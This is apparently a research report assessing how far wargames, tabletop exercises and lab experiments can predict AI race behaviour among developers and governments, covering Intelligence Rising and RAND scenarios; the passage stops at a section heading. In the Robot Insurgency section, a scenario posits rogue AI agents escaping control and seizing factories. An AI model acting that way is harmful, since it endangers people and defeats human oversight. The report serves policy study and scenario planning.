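# Wargames and behavioral experiments as evidence about AI race behavior

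## What games and experiments are asked to show about AI races

An AI race is a competition in which AI developers or states gain by reaching a capability before their rivals. Most discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a type of AI that could do most or all of the economically and militarily useful thinking that people now do. Private companies build the systems, and governments, above all those of the United States and China, support some companies and restrict others. Safety rules and international agreements depend on how the rivals will treat one another, but researchers have little direct observation to go on. They draw instead on history (chiefly the nuclear arms race), on mathematical models, and on wargames and laboratory experiments in which people play the rivals. This report covers the wargames and experiments.

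### The prediction

Many writers on AI expect that rival developers and governments will speed up, cut safety work and fail to cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, starts from the premise that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would therefore leave less time to solve the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) and draw time and money away from safety research. It would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and the secrecy that comes with racing would hinder public debate about the risks.

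People close to AI development often describe it as a race. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership, and Sergey Brin of Google, who pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid squandering their advantage over China. Such talk is good evidence that the participants see a race, but much weaker evidence that they will sacrifice safety to win it or refuse a workable agreement. Abraham and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic also publish extensive work on safety.

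### Why some people set the precedents aside

The usual way to fill the gap in evidence about AI races is to look at the nuclear arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and also collects objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Private firms dominate AI, while states controlled nuclear development early on. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software that changes from month to month. Governments broadly agreed about the nuclear danger after Hiroshima, but there is no such agreement about AI. As with any single precedent, nobody can check what would have happened under other conditions, and one case is too few to distinguish a general pattern from an accident.

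The nuclear record is also mixed. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, states would have handed control of nuclear technology to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They contrast it with the relative success of the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in their view became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. An AI forecast based on this history depends on which of those two moments the forecaster thinks the present resembles.

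Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, warns of what will not work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of this requires the two technologies to be closely alike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) grants that no analogy fits AI perfectly, but still takes nuclear arms control as its main guide because it is the fullest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements. These are fair reasons to consult the nuclear precedent when designing a treaty, but much weaker reasons to use it to predict whether today's developers will hold back or rush.

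### What formal theory supplies

Without precedents, researchers can still reason from assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early mathematical treatment of an AI race, justifies its use of a model on the grounds that there is not yet enough data.

Most such models rely on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be worse for every player than another outcome. When everyone in the stalls at a concert is standing, nobody can improve their view by sitting down alone, so everyone stays standing, although they would all see just as well, and more comfortably, if they all sat.

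Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

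Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is enmity. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at the equilibrium, *s* = μ/(*en*) (if the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety). With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and enmity of one half, it is zero. The model can therefore produce a deadly race or a perfectly safe one, depending on μ, enmity and the number of teams.

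Abraham and colleagues reach a similar fork with two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* from the riskier technology. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

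(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the left-hand side is 2. When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both get 5, although joint caution would have given them 6 each. When *c* is 3, joint caution becomes a Nash equilibrium alongside joint acceleration, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The model assumes that both countries hold the same estimates of reward and risk, which the paper lists as a limitation.

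Theorists also disagree about whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest. In their model, when two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. Fudenberg and Koh, in a 2026 model of two firms under a common risk of disaster, found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). They also found that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. These models describe different situations, so the results can all be correct. The models cannot establish which situation real developers are in, or whether people in that situation choose as the equations assume.

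Three claims about behavior carry most of the weight in the prediction, and each of them is open to test on people:

- Rivals overspend. In a contest, a competition in which every participant's spending is lost whether or not they win the prize, people put in more than they should.
- A lagging or threatened rival takes more risk than one that is ahead or feels secure.
- Agreements to slow down fail, because the parties never reach them or because somebody breaks them.

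Theory leaves each claim unsettled. Experimenters define overbidding as spending above the Nash equilibrium, so an equilibrium model cannot predict it, and it can only be found by observation. Armstrong and colleagues found that when each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams choose less safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes the dangerous risk because a runner-up is close behind. In the RAND model, whether agreements hold depends on the size of *c*, which nobody has measured.

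### Two ways of putting people in the race

A wargame is an exercise in which people play opposing actors, make decisions, and face the consequences of each other's choices. It need not involve war. For example, a café owner who hears that a chain is about to open across the street might ask two of her staff to play the chain for an afternoon. They cut prices, she responds, and her accountant decides how many customers each side would win. Deciding what a player's action leads to is called adjudication, and it can be done by rules, dice or a facilitator's judgement.

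Such games vary in scale. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes short decision games from full-scale wargames. In a decision game, people respond to a prompt for an hour or two, and often nothing follows from their answers. A full-scale wargame can last a week and take a year to prepare. Tabletop exercises fall between the two. They are short, discussion-based games around a scenario, usually run by one or a few facilitators. Intelligence Rising, the game about AI races that these researchers ran 43 times, is a tabletop exercise. Games also differ in purpose. The paper describes a classification by Bartels in which some games draw out experts' own picture of a problem, some look for new options, some judge players against a standard, and some compare decisions under different conditions.

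Laboratory experiments on races leave out most real-world detail so that researchers can make controlled comparisons. Volunteers play a simple game for real money, and the researchers change one feature of it for a randomly chosen group, then compare how the groups behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers as rival companies that repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They describe the direct evidence on races of this kind as limited, despite the large amount of theory.

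A wargame can include Taiwan, an election and a stolen AI model, but each run unfolds differently, and the facilitator decides part of what happens. An experiment can give hundreds of people the same choice, but usually not one that a chief executive has faced.

### Four things a study might show

Wargames and behavioral experiments can support conclusions of very different strength. A study might show that a behavior is possible, that a mechanism exists, that a change in conditions pushes behavior in a given direction, or how often real actors will behave that way. The question for each game and experiment below is which of these it shows.

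A single game can show that something is possible. If the staff playing the chain decide to sell coffee at a loss for a year, the café owner has learned of a move she might have missed. That helps her plan, but she hasn't learned how likely the move is. She should also ask whether the outcome was a result fixed by the rules, meaning one that the game's design makes likely whoever plays. Monopoly nearly always ends with one player owning almost everything because of its rules, so that ending isn't evidence about the players.

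To show a mechanism, a researcher must identify why the behavior occurs. If pupils rush because they can see others finishing, for example, hiding the others' progress should slow them down. An AI developer may hurry for reasons that have little to do with rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the contest itself from discounting, the preference for gains now over gains later, which would push even a company with no competitors to hurry. A wargame in which players explain their decisions can suggest a mechanism, but an experiment that removes the suspected cause is a stronger test.

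Showing the direction of an effect, meaning whether one thing rises or falls as another increases, requires a comparison. It also matters whether the researchers fixed their hypothesis before they saw the data (a pre-registered result) or noticed a pattern afterwards (an exploratory one), since anyone who searches a data set long enough will find some pattern by chance. The finding in the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper, that people who fall behind choose the unsafe option more, is exploratory.

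Frequency is the hardest of the four to establish, and it is what a forecaster most wants to know. The share of volunteers who choose unsafe development depends partly on payoffs that the experimenters set. Applying that share to companies or governments requires external validity, meaning that a result found in one setting holds in another. Fernández Domingos and Han note that their short two-player race leaves out regulators, reputations, public signals, uncertainty about what the technology can do, and the presence of many competitors. The direction of an effect is more likely than a percentage to hold despite such differences, since only its sign has to stay the same. But even that is an assumption, and people who reject the nuclear precedent because the actors and the technology were different have to explain why a volunteer playing a company is a closer match.

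## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about the years leading up to very advanced AI. Players divide into teams that run the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies, and a facilitator narrates the results of their choices. The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025, draws on 43 sessions that three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

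The game goes back to 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) joined a three-person role-play about AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* web page says the role-play "did not end well". For the next two years, Avin and his collaborators ran free-form games in which players could attempt almost anything, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the more structured version that came next. An online version followed during the pandemic. Its core rules stayed much the same throughout the 43 games, some of which people played in person on laptops.

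### How the game works

One company is American (Alphabet or Microsoft) and the other is Chinese (Tencent or Baidu). Most teams have two or three players. A session lasts about four hours. Each round takes roughly half an hour and represents two years, so a full game covers about a decade.

Each team has scores for four resources: hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion, laws and world events), cyber power (the ability to hack rivals and keep them out), and a budget that pays for the other three. Each team also has a stock of AI talent, a single number that represents its researchers, data and computing power. All teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

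A round begins with negotiation. Each team then divides its AI talent among research projects and chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from a new tax to a naval blockade. The designers set the limit at two to make attention scarce, so a president who uses both actions to get re-elected has none left for AI safety. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out the results together. A team can keep its research and one of its two actions secret by having the facilitator handle them privately.

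Research moves along a technology tree, a chart in which each technology opens up the ones beyond it. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the briefing slides for players, includes sample cards in which a general language model adds a point of AI talent and opens up two applications: a text-completion product worth a point of budget and an automated propaganda system worth a point of soft power. Some applications bring what the designers call concerns, harmful side effects that tend to lower global stability if nobody deals with them.

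At the fourth and last level, a team can build radically transformative AI, the game's name for AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This can be either AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialized systems that together can do the same work without any one system in charge.

According to the slides, a team wins if

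- one of its four resources is three points above the next highest team's and stays there for a full round, or
- it safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services.

Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anybody develops transformative AI with too little safety work behind it.

When a team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator almost always asks the team whether it would rather wait. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy in the same round, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending.

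An optional rule also covers treaties. Once the teams have agreed to limit AI development, the facilitator can secretly ask each team whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is easier if the teams put little effort into verification.

### An example round

The following round is invented but uses these rules. The teams are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Global stability has fallen to 4. China has 6 points of cyber power, and no other team has more than 4. Alphabet leads in AI and is one step short of the fourth level, but it has done little safety research.

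The teams talk for ten minutes. The Americans propose a treaty under which nobody starts on the fourth level until the safety research is finished, and everybody says they like it. Then each team writes down its moves. The United States uses both of its actions to promote the treaty. China publicly endorses the treaty and secretly funds a larger cyber force. Alphabet publicly announces a free tutoring product and secretly hires researchers. It also secretly puts four units of AI talent into the research that unlocks the fourth level and one unit into safety. Tencent puts its talent into products.

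The facilitator then rolls six-sided dice, each of which succeeds on a 5 or 6, a one-in-three chance. In the 2020 version of the game, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent. If a single success is enough, Alphabet's four dice give it an 80% chance of the breakthrough, and the lone safety researcher has a 33% chance. If the facilitator also gives China three dice for its cyber program, that program has a 70% chance.

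Both secret projects succeed. China now has 7 points of cyber power, three more than anyone else, and will win if it keeps that lead for another round. If American spies find out, the United States has one round to hack China's systems, build up its own or start a fight. Alphabet can offer a quicker option, trying for AGI immediately. The next round can be dangerous even if no player is naturally reckless, because the three-point rule has given the teams a deadline.

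### Who played and who kept the record

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. These games had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. These groups included seven think tanks or other non-governmental organizations, seven university courses, four AI companies and two insurance companies. In at least 10 games most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so.

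The evidence consists mainly of three facilitators' recollections. Avin ran 20 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill out a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of all games also had a report to the client. Alexander Saeri, the only author who did not run games, gave each facilitator a summary of that person's own forms. The facilitators separately listed what they had learned, then met to group their notes and name the groups.

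This procedure is a reasonable way to collect impressions, and it kept the three from copying one another's lists, but it cannot produce counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report how often things happened almost entirely in words rather than numbers.

| What happened | How often, by the facilitators' account |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| Governments competed by backing companies | Most games |
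| Governments raced each other directly | A large minority of games |
| The team or bloc in second place attacked the leader | Quite a few games |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly | Few games |
| Somebody broke such an agreement | Common |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| A team delayed the final deployment over imminent safety concerns | Never |

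### What the players did

The company teams competed for talent and favored research that would speed up further research. They also spent a good deal of time persuading both governments that AI safety mattered. But the teams pursuing radically transformative AI mostly left safety until the last moment, then rushed to fill the gaps or tried to get the governments to pay for it.

Teams split along national lines. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. American companies usually sided with their government too, often in return for concessions such as lenient regulation, but they acted without its knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did with theirs.

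Players used hacking from the early rounds on, and theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in the series. Military force seldom mattered much until the end, except around Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against the island mainly because of the competition for computing power. In the last rounds, the runner-up had a strong motive to attack. A typical case was a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to stop Alphabet's final project or steal the results.

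Players tended to negotiate treaties too late, in the closing minutes of the game. They usually failed to find terms that suited both governments, and often broke the hasty agreements they did reach. Games ended better when players had built trust over many game years and the treaty included serious verification.

No team delayed its final deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators stress this result because many of the players knew about AI risk and had argued for safety in character earlier in the same game. But they also say that players sometimes paused AI development before anyone reached the fourth level, and that this frequently led to better outcomes, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

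Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented two patterns from the games, races between companies and attacks by governments that were falling behind, as warnings from the game's developers. How seriously to take each warning depends on where the pattern came from.

### Patterns that the rules made likely

In the games, AI progress was nearly always too fast for governments because the designers set the pace faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to come away thinking that AI might advance faster than they had expected, and Avin and colleagues were already warning players about this bias in 2020. The faster pace also let them keep the politics familiar, since a game set in 2060 would need an invented world. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than the designers had intended, which supports their assumption, but the speed was still built into the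 game.

The lag of governments behind companies has a similar origin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. A foresighted government team could have kept up, and the facilitators can fairly report that few did. But a government team had two actions every two years, and its members might have first encountered the subject an hour earlier. Measuring the gap between companies and real governments would require another method.

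The build-up of arms and cyber forces follows quite directly from the victory conditions. A three-point lead in any one resource wins the game, so a team that secretly gathers cyber power is following the instructions in the briefing slides. The rules also help explain the attacks on the leader, because a team that is about to lose can see how close its rival is to winning and has little to gain by waiting.

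Teams can merge or develop radically transformative AI together, but a treaty that keeps the world stable without the technology does not count as a win. A team that prefers a lasting halt has to give up its own victory to get one. Facilitators also typically roll a die to decide the ending, even when nobody cheats on a treaty and everyone waits until safety looks very likely.

The small number of teams partly determined the blocs. Each country had one government and one company, and there was no European Union or independent start-up that might have disrupted the pairs. The facilitators say other actors had little effect in the early free-form games unless they could build advanced AI or govern the companies that did. This is a fair defense of leaving out small governments, but it is less convincing for start-ups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that start-ups, which appeared only as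 outside shocks, were leading the development of the most innovative AI.

The victory conditions alone may not explain the company races. The designers formalized those conditions only in the online version, and Avin and colleagues had already seen players in almost all the early structured games put every available resource into more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. This is about as close as the series comes to comparing two sets of rules, and it suggests that people will race without a formal prize. The comparison is weak, though, because they had played few structured games by then, and those games already had scarce talent and a technology tree that encouraged players to move from one advance to the next.

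### Patterns that the facilitator shaped

Some findings concern players' choices, and others concern the consequences. In a game with free-form actions, the facilitator decides most of those consequences.

Nationalization is the clearest example of how the facilitators' assumptions affected the results. The facilitators report that full nationalization of AI companies was acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often gave China an advantage. When an American team tried it, the facilitator required extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company. These obstacles are plausible, but the facilitator added them, and one who expected Congress to panic and pass a law in a week would have reported a different pattern.

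The same goes for the finding that military conflict never improved the ending. In the games, war destroyed data centers, killed or scattered researchers, wiped out safety work and pushed teams to deploy in a hurry. Only the hurried deployment was the players' behavior, while the other effects came from the facilitators' own model of war. Facilitators also sometimes introduced a scientific breakthrough as an independent discovery, which made it more likely that several companies would reach the last level at once. They also differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced system.

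The good results of early pauses also reflect how the game represents safety. A pause gave players time for safety research, and games with a pause tended to end better because the facilitators believed this research would make the final system safer. Whether a real pause would help depends on what researchers do with the time and what rivals do meanwhile. Groups that paused may also have been more cooperative from the start. Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they leaned toward cooperation, began early or recognized a common threat.

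The facilitators write that the games greatly increased their concern about a direct military conflict over AI. The concern has some basis, since players did choose to attack. But the same three facilitators decided how threatening each rival looked and how badly each attack went, so they could easily have become more confident in views they already held.

### Choices that players could have made differently

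The strongest behavioral finding in the study is that players refused to delay deployment. The rules allowed them to delay, and the facilitator offered that option aloud in almost every game, so they can't have overlooked it.

The rules did make waiting risky. Suppose a team's system has a 60% chance of being safe today and a 90% chance after another round of safety work. If the team cares only about its own victory (full enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues), it should wait only if its chance of still being first next round is above two thirds (0.6 ÷ 0.9). If it instead values a rival's safe success at half of its own, and the rival would also have a 60% chance of building a safe system, the threshold falls to one half. Whether waiting counts as restraint therefore depends on how literally players take the word "win". Teams have even less reason to wait on the last round, because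 they won't get another turn. Real developers also have deadlines, but the world continues after them, whereas the game ends after four hours.

The finding also covers only teams that had reached the fourth level, and a group inclined to stop might have stopped earlier. The early pauses show that some groups did. So the games suggest that players sometimes hold back for the sake of safety while the prize is some way off, but hardly ever once it is within reach. If that holds outside the game, the time to agree on a pause is well before anyone is close to needing one. The study can't establish whether it does, and it doesn't report how many pauses there were, how many teams reached the last step, or what odds those teams thought they faced.

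Broken treaties also look like a choice, but there were few treaties, so "common" refers to a small number of cases. And the facilitators say that usually at least one team defected, which doesn't mean that most teams did. If each of four teams keeps its word 80% of the time, at least one cheats in 59% of games (1 − 0.8⁴), so many teams may have been honest. Still, one cheat with large research resources may be enough to break a treaty, and the teams that cheated usually had them.

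The secret question about compliance may also have given some players the idea of cheating. But nobody accepted when the facilitators offered to delay deployment, which is hard to explain if players simply followed the facilitators' suggestions.

The unity of the Chinese teams is harder to interpret. Players cooperated without being told to, but they came to the game with an idea of how China works and may have been acting it out.

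### What the facilitators concede, and their defense

The people who designed the game also ran it, interpreted it and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions, both openly and without their noticing. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they shared lessons between games, so their accounts aren't independent.

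The players were also a narrow group, mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America who had heard about the game by word of mouth. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Many players were much more comfortable as Western leaders than as Chinese ones, and the facilitators doubt that even the comfortable players portrayed their roles accurately. Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The paper's remarks that China acted more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously therefore mainly reflect how Westerners imagine China.

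This selection of players could bias the results in either direction. The facilitators' emphasis on the final deployments suggests the argument that if even people who worry about AI risk rush ahead, others would rush at least as much. But the players were trying to behave as a chief executive or a president would. People who worry about AI risk often think that chief executives are reckless, and players who believe this will play them that way. The games may therefore reflect what this community expects from an AI race rather than what would happen in one.

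Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as designed mainly for teaching, but also useful for exploring plausible futures because players can try almost anything. CSER lists three aims: to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, to pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and to study how players think about the subject. A fast timeline and a rule that ends in disaster make sense for those aims, but the game's outcomes shouldn't be used to estimate how likely disaster is.

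This is a good defense of the game but only a partial defense of the paper. The series was useful as exploration because it produced some sequences of events that a planner could easily miss, such as careful safety work coming to nothing because a rival fears the winner's values and attacks first. However, the paper also advises governments to consider strict regulation before there is clear evidence of harm, and to prepare early for the possible nationalization of AI companies. There may be good arguments for both, but insofar as the advice relies on the games, it depends on real companies and governments behaving somewhat like the players. The game's value for teaching isn't evidence that they would.

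Evidence that the game teaches well is also limited. The facilitators think many players left with more respect for uncertainty, cybersecurity and how easily rivals can upset a plan, but they present these as impressions from conversations during and just after the games. CSER describes a more systematic evaluation, with surveys before and after play, and promises publications based on it. Such surveys can show whether players changed their minds but not whether their new beliefs are true, since a vivid game with a mistaken premise would also change minds.

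Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask other teams to develop and run their own role-plays of AI futures, in other parts of the world and with other kinds of players, so that people can compare the lessons. Some comparison is already possible because RAND has run tabletop exercises on advanced AI with different designers and rules.

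## RAND's and other tabletop exercises on advanced AI

RAND, an American policy research organization, runs a series of exercises on advanced AI called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours in about a year, up to the autumn of 2025. A run lasts two hours, so the average group had 13 or 14 players. In the RAND scenarios that bear most directly on an AI race, all the players advise the same US president, whereas players of Intelligence Rising run rival governments and companies.

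### The "Day After" method

RAND used the format, known as "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation long before it turned to AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later exercise in which senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry played through an imaginary information war.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI version works. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

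In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players advise again. The facilitator then asks them what they now think of their first recommendations. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second briefing doesn't depend on what the players recommended after the first, and there is hardly any adjudication.

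Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then identify the issues that decided the players' judgments, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wanted ready beforehand. Smith and colleagues argue that governments will probably make most AGI policy in response to crises, so it is worth finding out early what they would need. But analysts who look for missing capabilities and plans will nearly always find some. The design of the exercises therefore largely explains the repeated finding that the government needs more technical expertise and better plans, although the particular capabilities and plans identified can still be informative.

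The players are closer to real decision-makers than the students and enthusiasts who made up much of the Intelligence Rising sample, but the groups varied widely. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 players in all. Seven were current or former principals (officials at the level the game represents), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the last group had government experience, while the third group had one government staff member among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues combine the four discussions into one set of findings, so it is unclear whether officials leaned differently from analysts.

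### Two Moonshots: a rival announces a sprint

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario closest to an AI race. The scenario begins with an American intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

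The players had to decide how far to believe both claims. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how much further to go, depending on what they believed about AGI. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

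In the two-country model by Abraham and colleagues, each country has a single estimate of the value of coming first and a single estimate of the added risk. In Two Moonshots, people on the same committee disagreed about both, so a country's choice could depend on who is on the committee and who wins the argument.

The exercise can't show that the belief causes the advice. A person who already favors confronting China may find it easy to believe that China's lead would be permanent. RAND could test whether it does by telling some groups that a lead in AGI would last and others that rivals would copy the technology within months, then comparing their recommendations.

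RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on a related set of 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, about mass unemployment and the power of AI companies. Some players thought that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but that slowing down could cause the United States to lose economic and geopolitical ground. They found no easy way to avoid both risks. This suggests that a government might hold back for reasons unrelated to AI safety, which the simpler models of an AI race leave out.

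### Cyber Surprise: the attraction of striking early

RAND's most warlike recommendations come from Cyber Surprise, an exercise it ran six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarizes the results. In the scenario, China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As LING MAO repairs Chinese networks, American spies start to lose their longstanding access to them. A week later, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the culprit could also be a third party or an AI that its operators no longer control.

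Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access before it vanished. Some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought this could justify the risk of retaliation, even though they knew little about how good the Chinese system was or how close American models were to matching it.

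A small calculation shows why a closing window matters. Suppose the advisers think there is an even chance that LING MAO gives China a lasting lead. Successful sabotage is worth 10 to them if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Retaliation takes 2 off the value of any attempt, and an attempt today has a 60% chance of working. Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 1. If they wait a week and learn whether the lead is real, they can avoid a pointless attack. With the chance of success still at 60%, waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 − 2) = 2, which is better than attacking now. But if China's repairs cut the chance of success to 30%, waiting is worth only 0.5, so attacking today is better even though they don't yet know whether the lead is real.

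How fast access disappears can therefore make a cautious adviser aggressive, and RAND set that speed when it wrote the scenario. The players' reasoning is still evidence of a mechanism that could operate in a real crisis, since intelligence services do lose access when a target repairs its software. The six sessions don't establish how often advisers would recommend an attack if the window closed more slowly or if they had better information about what was behind it.

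### Robot Insurgency: the same attack with different culprits

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The exercise opens after a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, and that they are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

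The players' advice on China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues note that players saw these policies as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive measures.

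A common danger can thus make cooperation attractive even to officials who expect to confront a rival, if they recognize that both sides face it. In this exercise, the second briefing told them that an AI was to blame. In a real crisis, each government would have to reach that conclusion from its own evidence and believe that the other had reached it too.

### What a game without a rival leaves out

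No Chinese team took part in these three scenarios. Players of Cyber Surprise could recommend sabotage, but nobody had to decide on China's behalf whether to retaliate. In Two Moonshots, China starts its program regardless of what the Americans might have offered to prevent it. Because China's moves were set in advance, the exercises might produce good ideas and show whether the players tend to panic, but they can't show how China would respond to a US action.

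In an AI race, each side speeds up in response to the other. RAND's exercises cover one step of this process, in which Americans hear that China is ahead or about to be. What advisers favor at that step matters, because a government is unlikely to escalate if nobody around the president wants to. But the players faced no rival who could respond, and one might have changed their advice in either direction. They might have become more careful after suffering retaliation, or more hostile after watching the other side prepare an attack. The players also only gave advice, which a president might reject and Congress or the companies might resist.

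Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", a reasonable standard for a two-hour exercise. He also says the runs are forming an empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. That claim is fair if "people" means mostly American officials and analysts discussing one side's options. It would take much more to turn the series into a forecast of how the United States and China will treat each other.

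Other governments have now used the same one-sided format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet after criminals had exploited FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed AI model. The exercises test crisis management against a criminal group rather than a competing developer.

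### Tsunami and Breakwater: rivalry as the subject

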